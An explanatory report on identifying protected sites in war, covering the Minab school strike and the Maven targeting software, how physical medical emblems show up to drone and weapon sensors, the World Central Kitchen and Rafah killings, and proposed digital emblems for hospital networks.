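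A check against the no-strike list could also have caught the mistake. Officials have not said whether the school was on the list, but it probably was not, since the target developers did not know the building was a school. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP the list was well known to be out of date. He said Hegseth's cuts to the center had stopped its work on updating the list. Bryant has first-hand knowledge of the center's work, but his account does not establish that a fully staffed office would have reached this school before the war.

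### The warnings about old data

In July, CNN reported, based on three unnamed sources, that senior commanders had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the sources said the commanders went ahead out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war (summarized in Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that analysts could not update all the information in time.

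The reported warnings concerned the age of the intelligence and apparently did not identify this building as a school. Before the CNN report, Just Security argued that commanders would be unlikely to face liability under international criminal law unless someone had specifically warned them that the building was misclassified. A general warning about old data probably does not meet that standard, but it makes it much harder to argue that commanders did everything feasible to verify the target. Just Security considers dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge, because a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school.

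American procedure also includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign.

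*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a report for the news site Semafor, describes a further review that normally takes place 24 to 48 hours before a strike. People look over the targets and, if something seems odd, send the case to computer vision software that compares satellite images for changes. The weakness of this arrangement is that the software runs only if a person is already suspicious. A reviewer with an old label and no older images for comparison would have had little reason to request the software check.

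### What part Maven played

The main AI-assisted program in the campaign was the Maven Smart System, decision-support software built by Palantir. Maven combines satellite imagery, radar and intelligence reports, and staff can use it to plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days. It can suggest targets, help rank them and recommend weapons. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude summarize documents within Maven. Defense One (2026) cautions against equating Claude with the whole targeting system.

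In March, Central Command said it was using a range of AI tools in the war to manage data (Bloomberg Government, *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations*, 2026). American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

Public evidence does not establish that Maven recommended the school. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets within Maven on the first day, but does not say that the school was one of them. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that this attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered functions.

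Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that the humans who gather intelligence and maintain target lists were to blame. The naval base was a fixed site, probably on a list the military had built over decades, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school. That may be true of a system designed to run such a search on every target, but the military already had software for comparing images, and the error still went undetected.

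Later accounts gave the software a larger role. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a summary for the Ukrainian news site Focus, says Bloomberg's September investigation named Maven among the causes, alongside outdated data and old satellite images. O'Connor also mentions reports, based on information from US officials, that blamed overreliance on AI as well as outdated intelligence and ignored warnings.

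These accounts are more compatible than they seem. The label was wrong years before the war, so Maven did not create the original error. It could still have contributed by showing the old label alongside current information, making the label look recently checked. Just Security raises this possibility only for the case in which Maven used the DIA's codes without verifying them. Overreliance would then mean that staff skipped their own check because a target appeared in the program. That is plausible, but there is little public evidence for it.

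The speed of the process may have mattered more than any recommendation. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to confirm that targets are military. When software prepares targets faster than people can check them, operators must either strike fewer targets or spend less time checking each one.

The first wave was a partial exception, because planners can prepare fixed targets long before a war. If rechecking a target takes half an hour, ten analysts could recheck 1,000 targets in a little over six working days. Real vetting may take much longer, but the work seems manageable for a campaign planned in advance. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Maven program, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected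 career field and said that, as early as 2017, he could barely find people to fill its posts.

### What changed afterward

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. According to The Yeshiva World, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has added more publicly available information to give analysts a better picture of civilian activity. It has also strengthened the procedures for reviewing targets before commanders authorize a strike.

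These changes address the right problem, but Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a building as a probable school and an analyst agrees, the building's military code stays in the database until somebody changes it there. Another command that takes targets directly from the database could still receive the old label. The 2019 note failed in much the same way, because it was correct but was in a tool that the target developers did not use.

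It is also unclear how well the new functions work on sites less conspicuous than this school. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools to include features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them". Lewis thinks checking the results afterward matters most, since a military that does not assess its strikes cannot tell whether the tools help.

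### Which check would have caught the error

The following table estimates how different checks would have performed, given what is known about the school.

| Check before the strike | Would it probably have caught the error? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the target with the no-strike list | No | The school was probably not on the list |
| Copy the 2019 note into the target database | Yes | The analyst had already identified the school |
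| Compare new satellite images with old ones | Yes | The fence, entrances and sports field were visible |
| Search public maps, websites and business listings | Yes | The school had been online for years |
| Warn commanders that the data is old | No | They reportedly received such warnings and went ahead |
| Block targets with old data until someone reviews them | Probably | A reviewer with recent images would have had to look at the building |

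Linking the databases would have been the most direct solution, since it required no new intelligence and no AI. But it works only for sites where an analyst has already noticed the change. A person or an automated system has to re-examine the others.

The public search was probably the easiest remaining check. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti, and some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps. A program could make this comparison for every target and send any match with a school or clinic to a person. Coverage would be uneven because a village clinic may not have a website or appear on any map.

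Blocking every target with old data would cover those sites too, but it would also delay strikes on many real bases. Reed quotes the law professor Adil Haque, who notes that the intelligence on many of the Iranian targets was more than a decade old. A strict rule would have held up a large part of the first day's list, and commanders in a hurry would have looked for a way around it. A more practical rule would start with old records in populated areas and require new imagery for those before approval.

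Maven's new flags would probably also have picked up the school if the public information about it was in the system. But the flags are still only warnings, and the commanders reportedly bypassed the earlier ones. To prevent a similar strike, a flag would have to put the target on hold until a named person had reviewed recent evidence and recorded a decision. That person would also need a way to correct the database so that the school does not appear on the next target list.

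## Making physical emblems visible to sensors

Ambulances and aid convoys move too often for a no-strike list to cover them well, so their crews mark them with emblems instead. The red cross dates from 1864, when a soldier close enough to shoot at an ambulance could usually see the emblem too. A drone may now watch an ambulance from kilometers away through a heat-sensing camera, which may not show a painted emblem, and a shell that steers only by satellite navigation has no camera.

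### How many pixels a red cross needs

A digital camera divides a scene into pixels, and software can read a red cross only if the cross covers enough of them. The number depends on the emblem's width W, its distance R, the focal length of the lens f and the spacing between pixels on the sensor p:

pixels across the emblem = (W × f) / (R × p)

Suppose an ambulance has a cross 1 meter wide on its roof, and a small drone is 2,000 meters away. The drone's camera has a 50-millimeter lens and pixels 5 micrometers apart. Each pixel covers 0.2 meters of the roof, so the cross is 5 pixels wide. A red cross usually consists of five equal squares, so each arm is a third of the full width. That is less than 2 pixels, so the cross appears in the image as a reddish blob.

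A common rule of thumb comes from John Johnson, an American military engineer who tested human observers in the 1950s. He found that they had about an even chance of recognizing an object's type when four pairs of light and dark lines fit across its narrower side, which takes about 8 pixels. By that standard, the drone would have to come within 1,250 meters to recognize the cross. A system that must rarely miss an ambulance would need more pixels, since an even chance means missing about half of them.

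The table below applies the formula to two emblem sizes. The thermal camera has the same lens, but its pixels are 12 micrometers apart, which is typical for this type of sensor.

| Distance | 1 m emblem, daylight camera | 1 m emblem, thermal camera | 5 m emblem, daylight camera | 5 m emblem, thermal camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 20 pixels | 8 pixels | 100 pixels | 42 pixels |
| 1,000 m | 10 pixels | 4 pixels | 50 pixels | 21 pixels |
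| 2,000 m | 5 pixels | 2 pixels | 25 pixels | 10 pixels |
| 5,000 m | 2 pixels | less than 1 pixel | 10 pixels | 4 pixels |

Large military drones carry much longer lenses, and a lens ten times as long puts ten times as many pixels across an emblem. Viewing angle and image processing can reduce that number. From 30 degrees above the horizon, an emblem on a flat roof looks only half as tall as it does from directly overhead. Recognition software also often shrinks each image to save computing power. At a third of the image's original width, a cross that was 10 pixels wide is only about 3 pixels wide.

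The faster a weapon travels, the less time it has to react. A cruise missile flying at 250 meters per second covers the last 1,250 meters in 5 seconds. In that time its software would have to detect the cross, check whether it is genuine and, if so, steer the missile somewhere harmless. A drone circling at the same distance can keep scanning for minutes.

### Why paint disappears at night

An ordinary camera records reflected light, and red and white paint reflect different colors. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation a surface emits, at wavelengths of roughly 8 to 14 micrometers. The amount depends on the surface's temperature and its emissivity, which is how much it emits as a fraction of the maximum possible at that temperature.

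Most paints have an emissivity of around 0.9, whatever their color. After sunset, the red and white parts of a roof cool to about the same temperature and emit about the same amount of infrared radiation, so a red cross painted on the roof can disappear from a thermal image. A longer lens doesn't help, because the extra pixels all record nearly the same value. In daytime the cross may still show faintly, since red paint absorbs more sunlight than white and gets warmer.

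Night-vision goggles amplify faint visible light and near-infrared light, which has wavelengths just beyond red. Many red pigments let near-infrared light through to the layer underneath. If that layer is white, it reflects the light, and a red cross looks as bright as its background. Annex I of Additional Protocol I, which contains the technical rules on identifying medical units, recommends painting the red part over a black primer. The primer absorbs near-infrared light and makes the cross look dark through the goggles, but it makes little difference to a thermal camera.

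An emblem shows up in a thermal image only if it differs from its background in temperature or emissivity. A crew could use electrically heated panels or strips of bare aluminum foil. Foil emits very little radiation and mostly reflects its surroundings, so on a clear night a foil cross on a roof reflects the cold sky and looks much colder than the paint around it. The contrast weakens under low cloud, which is warmer than clear sky, or when dirt covers the foil.

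### What Annex I already allows

Annex I, in the version in force since 1994, allows medical units to light the emblem at night and to make it from materials that sensors can recognize. The emblem should be as large as the circumstances call for and visible from as far away as possible, particularly from the air. But the annex sets no minimum size, so a programmer cannot use it to calculate a distance at which every emblem should be readable.

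The annex also provides for several signals that need no paint:

- **Light.** A flashing blue light identifies medical aircraft, and no other aircraft may use it. Hospital ships and other protected vessels should show one too.
- **Radio.** A medical transport can broadcast an international urgency call followed by the word "medical", then give its identity, position, route and expected times.
- **Radar.** A transponder on an aircraft or ship can answer a radar pulse with an identifying code.
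- **Underwater sound.** A ship can identify itself to submarines with an acoustic signal.

The flashing blue light used to identify medical transports would be easy for software to recognize. Its recommended rate is 60 to 100 flashes per minute, which ordinary video at 25 frames per second is fast enough to measure. On land, however, other vehicles may use flashing blue lights unless the warring parties agree to reserve them for medical vehicles. A blue light on a road could belong to a police car, so it justifies a closer look but does not prove that the vehicle is an ambulance.

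All the signals are optional, and they mainly suit aircraft and ships, which already carry radios and transponders for traffic control. A field ambulance usually has no transponder, and a cheap attack drone has no receiver to detect one. The protocol includes a simplified procedure for revising Annex I without reopening the rest of the treaty. States used it for the 1994 version and could use it again to add signals for land vehicles.

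### An emblem for several frequency bands

In *A next-generation protective emblem* (2024), Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues expand their 2023 proposal for marks that different kinds of weapon sensors could detect. The German defense ministry funded the work. One of the paper's examples is the SMArt 155, an artillery shell that searches an area around 150 meters in radius and attacks without human confirmation. The shell checks an object's shape, material and temperature, and attacks if two of the three match its target. Several armies use the same armored vehicle to carry combat troops and as an ambulance. The ambulance version could match on all three criteria, and a painted cross would not affect any of them.

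The following table summarizes how marks would appear to the main types of sensor. It combines the paper's survey with the physics described above.

| Sensor | Does a painted cross show? | What could show instead |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight camera | Yes, if it covers enough pixels | Larger emblem, flashing light |
| Night-vision device | Only with suitable paint or lighting | Black primer, near-infrared lamp |
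| Thermal camera | Barely or not at all at night | Foil, heated panel |
| Radar | No | Radar beacon or transponder |
| Laser seeker | No | Nothing, because it follows a laser spot |
| Satellite navigation only | No | Nothing, unless the weapon also has a receiver |

For a hospital, the paper proposes a radar beacon that continuously broadcasts the hospital's position and a code. An approaching weapon would check both against a database, then send a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital, like those used to track goods in shops and warehouses. Once the tag replied, the weapon would break off its attack. Hinck and colleagues estimate that the beacon could give up to 30 seconds' notice before a missile arrived. A missile traveling at 250 meters per second would then pick up the signal as far as 7.5 kilometers away, much farther than a camera with a short lens could read an emblem on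 the roof.

The proposal's weakness is that the weapon breaks off its attack only after every step has succeeded. Suppose the beacon signal gets through in 95 percent of cases, the database query in 90 percent and the tag's reply in 80 percent. If the failures are independent, all three steps succeed in only 68 percent of cases (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80), and the weapon would fail to recognize nearly a third of the hospitals. A safer design would pause the attack at the first signal and use the later steps to decide whether to resume. A counterfeit beacon could then stop an attack more easily, which is why the proposal also includes signed digital certificates.

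Moving units are harder because a database of fixed positions cannot include them. A powerful beacon on an armored ambulance would also reveal the position of nearby troops. The paper therefore recommends short-range tags or visual emblems for vehicles. Medics on foot cannot carry a radar beacon.

For people, the paper instead proposes tagging every portable weapon and having autonomous systems treat anyone without a tag as protected. This would put the burden of tagging on fighters, and a broken tag would make a system mistake a fighter for a protected person rather than the other way around. But every arms manufacturer would have to cooperate, and an army could make its soldiers immune by removing the tags from their weapons. The scheme would also endanger medics who lawfully carry weapons, because the tags would identify them as fighters.

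The third part of the proposal is camera software that recognizes emblems, the wounded, and people who surrender, much as cars recognize traffic signs. The model would combine daylight and thermal images. Its training data would include equal amounts of day and night footage, varied weather and camera resolutions, and synthetic scenes for places where no real footage exists. The comparison with traffic signs is encouraging, but signs are much easier to recognize because road authorities standardize their size and position, drivers pass close to them, and the software does not have to work under fire.

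Another proposal would make field hospitals recognizable to missiles that navigate by comparing the ground's height with a stored map. An army could arrange the hospital's tents or containers in a cross of fixed dimensions, which the missile's radar altimeter would detect. This would work in the dark and without power, but only for large hospitals and only if the missile flew over enough of the cross to measure it.

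Hinck and colleagues report no tests in either version of their paper. They did not build a beacon, train a model or measure how often a weapon would detect an emblem. Their ranges for each technology are estimates, and they warn that the ranges can vary greatly with weather, antennas and transmitter power. They put the range of painted signs at only about 100 meters, while the pixel formula gives 1,250 meters for a cross 1 meter wide. Field trials with real sensors would settle these differences fairly cheaply, and could start with foil and lights before anyone fits radar beacons to hospitals.

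### The World Central Kitchen strikes

On the night of April 1, 2024, Israeli forces struck three vehicles of World Central Kitchen, an American charity delivering food in Gaza, and killed seven people. The charity had put its logo on the vehicles' roofs. CNN (2024) described a hole through one car's marked roof. In *Strike That Killed World Central Kitchen Workers* (2024), Bellingcat analyzed photographs and video and judged that the markings were probably visible to the drone, depending on its optics.

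The Israeli military's investigation found that the drone operators could not see the roof stickers in the dark. Australia, which lost a citizen in the attack, appointed Air Chief Marshal Mark Binskin to examine the Israeli response. Binskin watched the unedited 90-minute drone video, and his *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024) accepts this finding. The report does not specify the type of camera, but a sticker on a painted roof would have almost no contrast in a thermal image.

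The military already had better information than the stickers could provide. World Central Kitchen had submitted the planned route, identified the vehicles and supplied photographs of the people in them. These details were in an annex that Israel's Southern Command distributed hours after the main order, and they never reached the brigade or the drone operator. According to Binskin, officers who knew the plan interpreted the scene differently from those who did not.

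Officers saw a guard on one of the aid trucks fire into the air and concluded that Hamas had hijacked the convoy. At the warehouse they asked for permission to strike the escort vehicles, but their superiors refused because the aid trucks were too close. A drone operator then mistakenly thought a driver was putting a gun into one of the charity's cars. The guards who did appear to be armed drove north in another vehicle, while the charity's three cars headed for the coast. Missiles hit those three cars one after another between 11:09 and 11:13 p.m.

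A logo visible at night might not have saved the aid workers. The officers believed Hamas had taken over the charity's convoy, so they would have expected to see the charity's logo. Software trained to find red crosses would not have detected the logo, which is not a protective emblem. Live positions from the three cars, matched to the approved vehicle list, would have been more useful. Binskin recommends sharing satellite positioning data, along with markers for day and night and a reliable way to talk to aid workers in real time.

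The biggest failure came after the first missile. Survivors moved to the second car and then to the third, and the brigade struck both without identifying them again, violating the military's own procedures. Binskin estimates that one person died in the first strike and six in the next two. Targeting software could require a new identification for every vehicle, although the same people might have repeated their mistake in the two minutes between strikes.

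In August 2026 the military announced that it would not open a criminal investigation. It acknowledged serious failures and said staff had tried for about half an hour to contact the charity, according to Israel National News' *IDF releases findings in 5 major Gaza incidents* (2026). The announcement also said the cars had left the agreed route. Binskin had concluded that this played no part, because the officers had decided to strike before the cars turned. World Central Kitchen called the military's account untrue, Frankel and Magdy report in *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* (2026). Binskin's conclusion about the route seems more reliable, since it rests on the full video and interviews with the Israeli investigators.

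### The killing of medics in Rafah

Before dawn on March 23, 2025, Israeli troops lying in ambush near Rafah, in southern Gaza, fired on an ambulance that they took for a Hamas police vehicle. About an hour later, they fired on the ambulances and fire truck that came to look for it, and then on a United Nations vehicle. They killed 15 rescue and aid workers.

The military first said the vehicles approached without headlights or emergency signals. It withdrew that account after a video emerged from the phone of one of the dead medics. Bellingcat's *What Audio Analysis Reveals About Aid Workers Killed in Gaza* (2025) counts at least four vehicles with emergency lights flashing when the shooting started. The video also shows the vehicles' markings and some medics' reflective clothing.

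The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) *Summary of the Examination Into the Incident Involving Rescue Teams and Vehicles* (2025) blames "poor night visibility" for the troops' failure to recognize the rescue vehicles. Fabian's *Admitting 'errors,' IDF fires officer over killing of 15 rescue workers* reports the inquiry's finding that drone operators warned the troops about a suspicious convoy but could not tell that it consisted of ambulances. According to the inquiry, the deputy battalion commander, who fired first, could see only the fire truck and mistook it for an ordinary truck because he did not have a full view of its lights. Gulf Today's *Israeli probe into killings of 15 Palestinian medics in Gaza* (2025) reports that the military also said flashing lights were less visible on night-vision drones and goggles.

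Two research groups, Earshot and Forensic Architecture, reached a different conclusion in *Israeli Executions of Palestinian Aid Workers and Efforts to Conceal Evidence* (2026). They combined a 3D model of the site with the medic's video, other recordings and interviews with both surviving medics, and used echoes in the recordings to work out where the soldiers stood. They found that the soldiers were on high ground with nothing blocking their view, and that the lights and markings would have been clearly visible. They also concluded that soldiers shot several of the aid workers at close range, whereas the military's inquiry found no evidence of executions.

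The Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that the military had omitted important findings from its published summary. According to Earshot and Forensic Architecture, these included a reconstruction with the unit's commanding officer, which showed that the flashing lights were clearly visible from the unit's position. The unit had also received a warning to expect more ambulances in the area.

The military's explanation is plausible for the drone operators. An emergency light that looks bright to the eye may barely register on a thermal camera because it emits mostly visible light. The explanation is much less plausible for the troops on the ground. Fabian reports that the vehicles stopped about 20 meters from some of them, close enough to see a flashing light with the naked eye. The commander's view may have been blocked, but the soldiers beside him could have had a better one.

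A drone with both kinds of camera could reduce this problem by checking the daylight camera for regular flashes even at night, when headlights and emergency lights stand out. In Rafah, the drone operators might then have warned the troops of "possible ambulances" instead of a "suspicious convoy". The warning they gave mattered because the troops were already expecting more Hamas vehicles after the first shooting.

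But better sensors would not have saved the last victim. Fabian reports that the troops recognized the clearly labeled UN vehicle and fired on it anyway, against protocol. The military said the troops wanted to make the vehicle leave. Frankel and Magdy report that in August 2026 the military opened a criminal investigation into the Rafah killings.

### Whether marks draw fire

These improvements help only if medics want the enemy to see them, and many in Ukraine do not. Ukrainian medics have repeatedly told journalists that they remove red crosses or drive unmarked vehicles because Russian drone crews and gunners look for ambulances. In 2024 the World Health Organization reported that ambulance and other medical transport crews in Ukraine were about three times as likely to be injured or killed as other health workers.

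This evidence does not isolate the effect of the emblem. Ambulances drive toward places under fire, so their crews would face more danger than hospital staff even if nobody aimed at them. There seems to be no public comparison of losses among marked and unmarked vehicles on the same roads. Their accounts are still important, because the medics have direct experience and a strong incentive to judge the risk correctly.

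Hinck and colleagues reproduce frames from online videos that drones recorded just before dropping explosives on soldiers. One shows two paramedics carrying someone on a stretcher, and others show wounded men. In these cases a human operator could clearly see people who were visibly out of the fight or helping the wounded. A brighter emblem would probably have made no difference, or would have helped the operator find them sooner.

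Whether marking reduces attacks depends on how many opponents respect the emblem. As an illustration, suppose drone crews attack an unmarked ambulance in 20 of 100 encounters. If the ambulance is clearly marked, crews that respect the emblem attack in only 2 of 100, by mistake, while crews that hunt medics attack in 40. Marking then reduces total attacks as long as hostile crews account for less than about 47 percent of encounters. If the mark is hard to see at night, and crews that respect it still attack in 15 of 100, the limit falls to 20 percent. Displaying the same emblem can therefore be worthwhile in some wars and dangerous in others.

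They also suggest that visibility partly answers the objection. If hostile crews can read a mark by day but a law-abiding force's thermal cameras cannot read it at night, medics face most of the danger and get little of the benefit. Improving the mark helps only if the other side's crews and software also have instructions to hold back when they detect it.

A large hospital risks much less by displaying an emblem than a camouflaged aid station near the front does, because the enemy usually knows where the hospital is already. An emblem on its roof may also stop an attacker who has mistaken the hospital for another building, as the American crew did in Kunduz.

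Marks that medics can switch off are a reasonable compromise for mobile units. A crew could turn on a light, heated panel or short-range tag when loading casualties in the open and turn it off near hidden troops. An autonomous weapon would still have to treat an unmarked ambulance as possibly protected, because the crew may have had good reason to switch the mark off.

Visible marks also make it harder to excuse an attack. In Rafah, the flashing lights did not protect the medics, but video of the lights, recovered from a dead medic's phone, forced the military to withdraw its first account. An autonomous weapon could save the images in which its software detected an emblem and log what it did next, so that investigators would not have to depend on a victim's recording.

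## Digital emblems for computer networks

An intruder on a hospital's network cannot see the red cross on the roof, and a server that stores X-rays can look much like one that stores ammunition orders. A digital emblem would use machine-readable, cryptographically signed data to mark a computer or online service as protected under the law of war. The ICRC has led work on one since 2020, and so far there is a prototype.

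*Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025) retells the ICRC's example of how a digital emblem might work. During a war, one country's malware spreads automatically among the computers that manage the other country's military supplies. The attackers discover that some computers in the malware's path carry digital emblems and belong to a hospital, so they change the malware to avoid them.

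The emblem gives attackers information but cannot block an attack. *Le CICR teste son emblème destiné à signaler les infrastructures numériques* (ICTjournal, 2026) explains that the emblem creates no new legal protection and does not replace ordinary security measures. Its main audience is armed forces, which already have a duty to spare medical services. *Problem Statement for a Digital Emblem* (Linker, 2024) suggests that other hackers might respect it too, if only to avoid the attention that attacking a marked hospital would bring. Software could check for emblems automatically, but this does not mean that AI agents would.

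### What a digital emblem has to do

A soldier can look at a hospital's emblem through binoculars without anyone inside noticing, but checking for an emblem on a network usually means sending a request, which the other side can record. If only attackers sent these requests, an army could treat each one as early warning of an attack on its own servers, and attackers would soon stop checking. Linker therefore requires "covert inspection", meaning that checking an emblem must not reveal that anyone has checked it. For example, a marked computer could send its emblem to everyone who contacts it, so that an attacker looks like any other visitor.

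The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is drafting its own requirements. The July 2026 draft, *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), relaxes the rule slightly. A design may let some parties notice a check if, for example, the attacker can hide among a large enough group of others making similar requests. The designers must state who could notice and under what conditions.

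Attackers also need to trust the emblem, since an army could otherwise copy a hospital's emblem onto any server. Under the law of war, each state decides who may use the emblem under its authority, so a digital emblem has to work with many independent authorities rather than a single worldwide office. Anyone must be able to check which authority approved an emblem. The signature is also evidence of who issued the emblem, so issuers can be held accountable for marking computers that should not have been marked.

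Medics sometimes take the red cross off their ambulances, and hospitals need the same option for digital emblems. Fainchtein and colleagues define removal strictly: afterward, nobody should be able to tell that the computer ever had an emblem, so letting one expire does not count as removal. This is difficult with signed data, because anyone who saved a copy can still prove that the emblem existed. Designers must therefore specify when it is acceptable for someone to learn that a removed emblem existed.

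Covert inspection also makes attacks harder to investigate. A public record could show that an emblem was available at the time of the attack, but if the inspection was covert, the hospital cannot prove that the attacker retrieved the emblem. Only the attacker can show that it also verified the emblem, so an army that wants to demonstrate good faith would have to keep its own records.

An emblem may mark only systems used exclusively for protected purposes. A data center that handles both patient records and military logistics does not qualify, even though an attack on it could still be unlawful.

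### How ADEM works

The ICRC chose the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM), a design from a joint research center of ETH Zurich and the University of Bonn. *ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026) sets out the emblem's format and rules for trust.

ADEM relies on digital signatures. An organization keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It signs a statement with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check who signed the statement and whether someone has altered it. For example, a hospital could sign a statement that marks the computers under its domain name, hospital.example, as protected.

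The hospital first commits to a key by obtaining an ordinary website certificate whose list of domain names includes a fingerprint of the key. The certificate must appear in the Certificate Transparency logs, which are public records that help expose fraudulent certificates. The hospital then cannot deny having used the key or show different keys to different people. However, nobody can delete a log entry, so the logs will always show that the hospital prepared to issue emblems, though not which computers it marked.

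An authority, such as a government ministry, then signs an endorsement stating that the key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems. The authority can restrict the endorsement to certain addresses and set a maximum lifetime for each emblem. Several authorities can endorse the same hospital, which is useful because the enemy may not trust the hospital's own government.

The hospital can now sign the emblem itself, which contains:

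- the hospital's identity, normally the address of its website;
- the computers it marks, listed by internet address or domain name;
- its dates of issue, start and expiry;
- optionally, its purpose and the channels that may carry it.

Linker's sample emblem covers one internet address and expires after about 31 days. An emblem can also cover a block of addresses or every name under a domain. An emblem for all names under hospital.example marks every computer those names point to and every service on those computers, so the hospital must keep military work off all of them.

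The emblem then has to reach the attacker. The Domain Name System (DNS), which translates domain names into numerical addresses, can also store short text records. In *ADEM*, a companion draft on distribution through the DNS, Linker (2026) puts the emblem and each endorsement in separate text records. An attacker who looks up the text records for hospital.example would be unlikely to stand out, because mail servers look up the same kind of record to detect forged email. A lookup for an infusion pump's domain name would be more suspicious, unless the attacker used a large public DNS service that hid who was asking. The draft's security section is still blank, so it is unclear how covert Linker considers DNS lookups to be.

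ADEM can also use UDP and ICMP, two simple ways to send short messages between computers. A marked machine can use them to send its emblem to any computer that contacts it, even on an internal network without access to the public DNS. The original academic design also used TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, but the January 2026 specification does not list it. Attackers have to check every channel before they can conclude that a computer has no emblem, so each additional channel makes more work for them.

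Once the emblem arrives, the attacker's software checks the signatures, the expiry dates and any restrictions in the endorsements. If nothing is wrong with a signed emblem, there are three possible levels of result:

| Result | What the check has established |
|---|---|
| Signed | Valid signatures link the emblem to a key |
| Organizational | The key also belongs to the organization named in the emblem |
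| Endorsed | Another organization has also vouched for that key |

Each result is also either "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether the attacker already trusts one of the keys involved.

Under ADEM, attackers decide whom to trust. Linker suggests that a military unit could use the keys of its own state and allies. But those governments will rarely have endorsed an enemy hospital, which is the case that matters most. The unit would need either to obtain and trust the enemy ministry's key or to rely on an endorsement from a neutral organization that both sides accept. Governments could exchange keys before a war, as Article 12 of Additional Protocol I already invites them to exchange the locations of medical units.

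A field hospital may not have time to arrange any of this in an emergency, but it can sign an emblem with a new key and send the key to the other side by another route. Linker strongly advises against accepting such an emblem until someone has confirmed the key.

### The DNS draft

The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University produced a competing proposal, *Digital Emblems* (Haberman, 2024), which relies entirely on the DNS. An organization publishes its emblem in a new type of DNS record and its signing key in another. Software looks up both and checks the signature. DNSSEC, a system of signatures that runs from the root of the DNS down to individual domains, protects the records from tampering.

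Emblems published in DNS may be easier to run than ADEM for an organization that already uses DNSSEC. DNSSEC can also prove that a record does not exist. An ADEM emblem carries its own signatures, so it can travel over an insecure channel, but if no emblem arrives, somebody may have blocked it. An attacker's software should not treat a failed lookup as proof that a computer is unmarked, just as targeting software should not treat a missing no-strike list as an empty one.

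Haberman's emblem could mark people, vehicles, buildings and diplomatic pouches as well as computers, and a scanner could read it from a printed code or a radio tag. Haberman also sees a weakness in physical emblems because nobody can prove whether someone has looked for them. A record of each check would be useful when a customs officer inspects a diplomatic pouch, but on a network it could prevent covert inspection. According to Linker, the ICRC found ADEM more suitable because it marks digital assets and leaves physical ones to the existing emblems.

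The DNS draft also contains a legal error. Its verification procedure ends by stating that the target has protection if the signature is valid and that "in all other cases, it does not", but a hospital's protection does not depend on an emblem.

### Copied emblems and Oblivious Digital Tokens

Both designs depend on the network administrator being honest. Liskij and colleagues describe how a dishonest administrator could give a military computer the internet address that a hospital's emblem covers, or route the military computer's traffic through a marked hospital machine. In both cases, attackers would see a genuine emblem with valid signatures, because the emblem identifies an address and not the physical machine behind it.

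Their alternative, the Oblivious Digital Token, is a fresh proof that the device generates for each connection. It needs a secure area of the processor that even the computer's administrator cannot read or alter, such as Intel SGX or Arm TrustZone. A neutral organization, such as the ICRC, installs software and a private key there. The check then works as follows:

1. The attacker secretly installs a small program on the target computer.
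2. The program opens an ordinary encrypted connection to a server that the attacker controls.
3. The software in the secure area measures the memory of the program making the connection, and sends a signed token based on that measurement.
4. The attacker's server checks the signature and tests whether the measurement matches the program. A match shows that the program is on the same machine as the secure area.

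The attacker can check a guess about the measurement but learns nothing else about the computer. The secure software sends a token with every outgoing encrypted connection, so neither the software nor the administrator can tell which server belongs to an attacker.

Liskij and colleagues built a prototype using SGX, a type of secure hardware. They also used Tamarin, a program that analyzes security protocols, to prove that an unprotected device cannot produce a valid token as long as the secure hardware works. Each token takes about 144 milliseconds to generate, so a workstation that opens 10,000 connections a day would spend 24 minutes producing tokens. However, the hardware is not perfectly secure, and someone who extracted the key could clone the token.

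A bigger drawback is that attackers must break into a computer before they can tell whether it belongs to a hospital. Liskij and colleagues argue that this is necessary when an opponent controls the network, because names and addresses then prove nothing about a physical machine. But the break-in could itself disrupt medical equipment, and malware that destroys data on arrival leaves no time to check for an emblem. Many medical devices also can't carry an emblem because they have too little computing power or run software that the hospital cannot modify.

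| | ADEM | DNS draft | Oblivious Digital Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it marks | Computers, services and networks | Computers, people and objects | Individual devices |
| When attackers can check | Before a break-in | Before a break-in | After a break-in |
| Can the target notice the check? | Depends on the channel | Possibly, from DNS lookups | Not from the check itself |
| Can an unprotected computer use it? | Yes, by taking over a marked address | Yes, in the same way | Only if someone defeats the secure hardware |
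| Does it need special hardware? | No | No | Yes |

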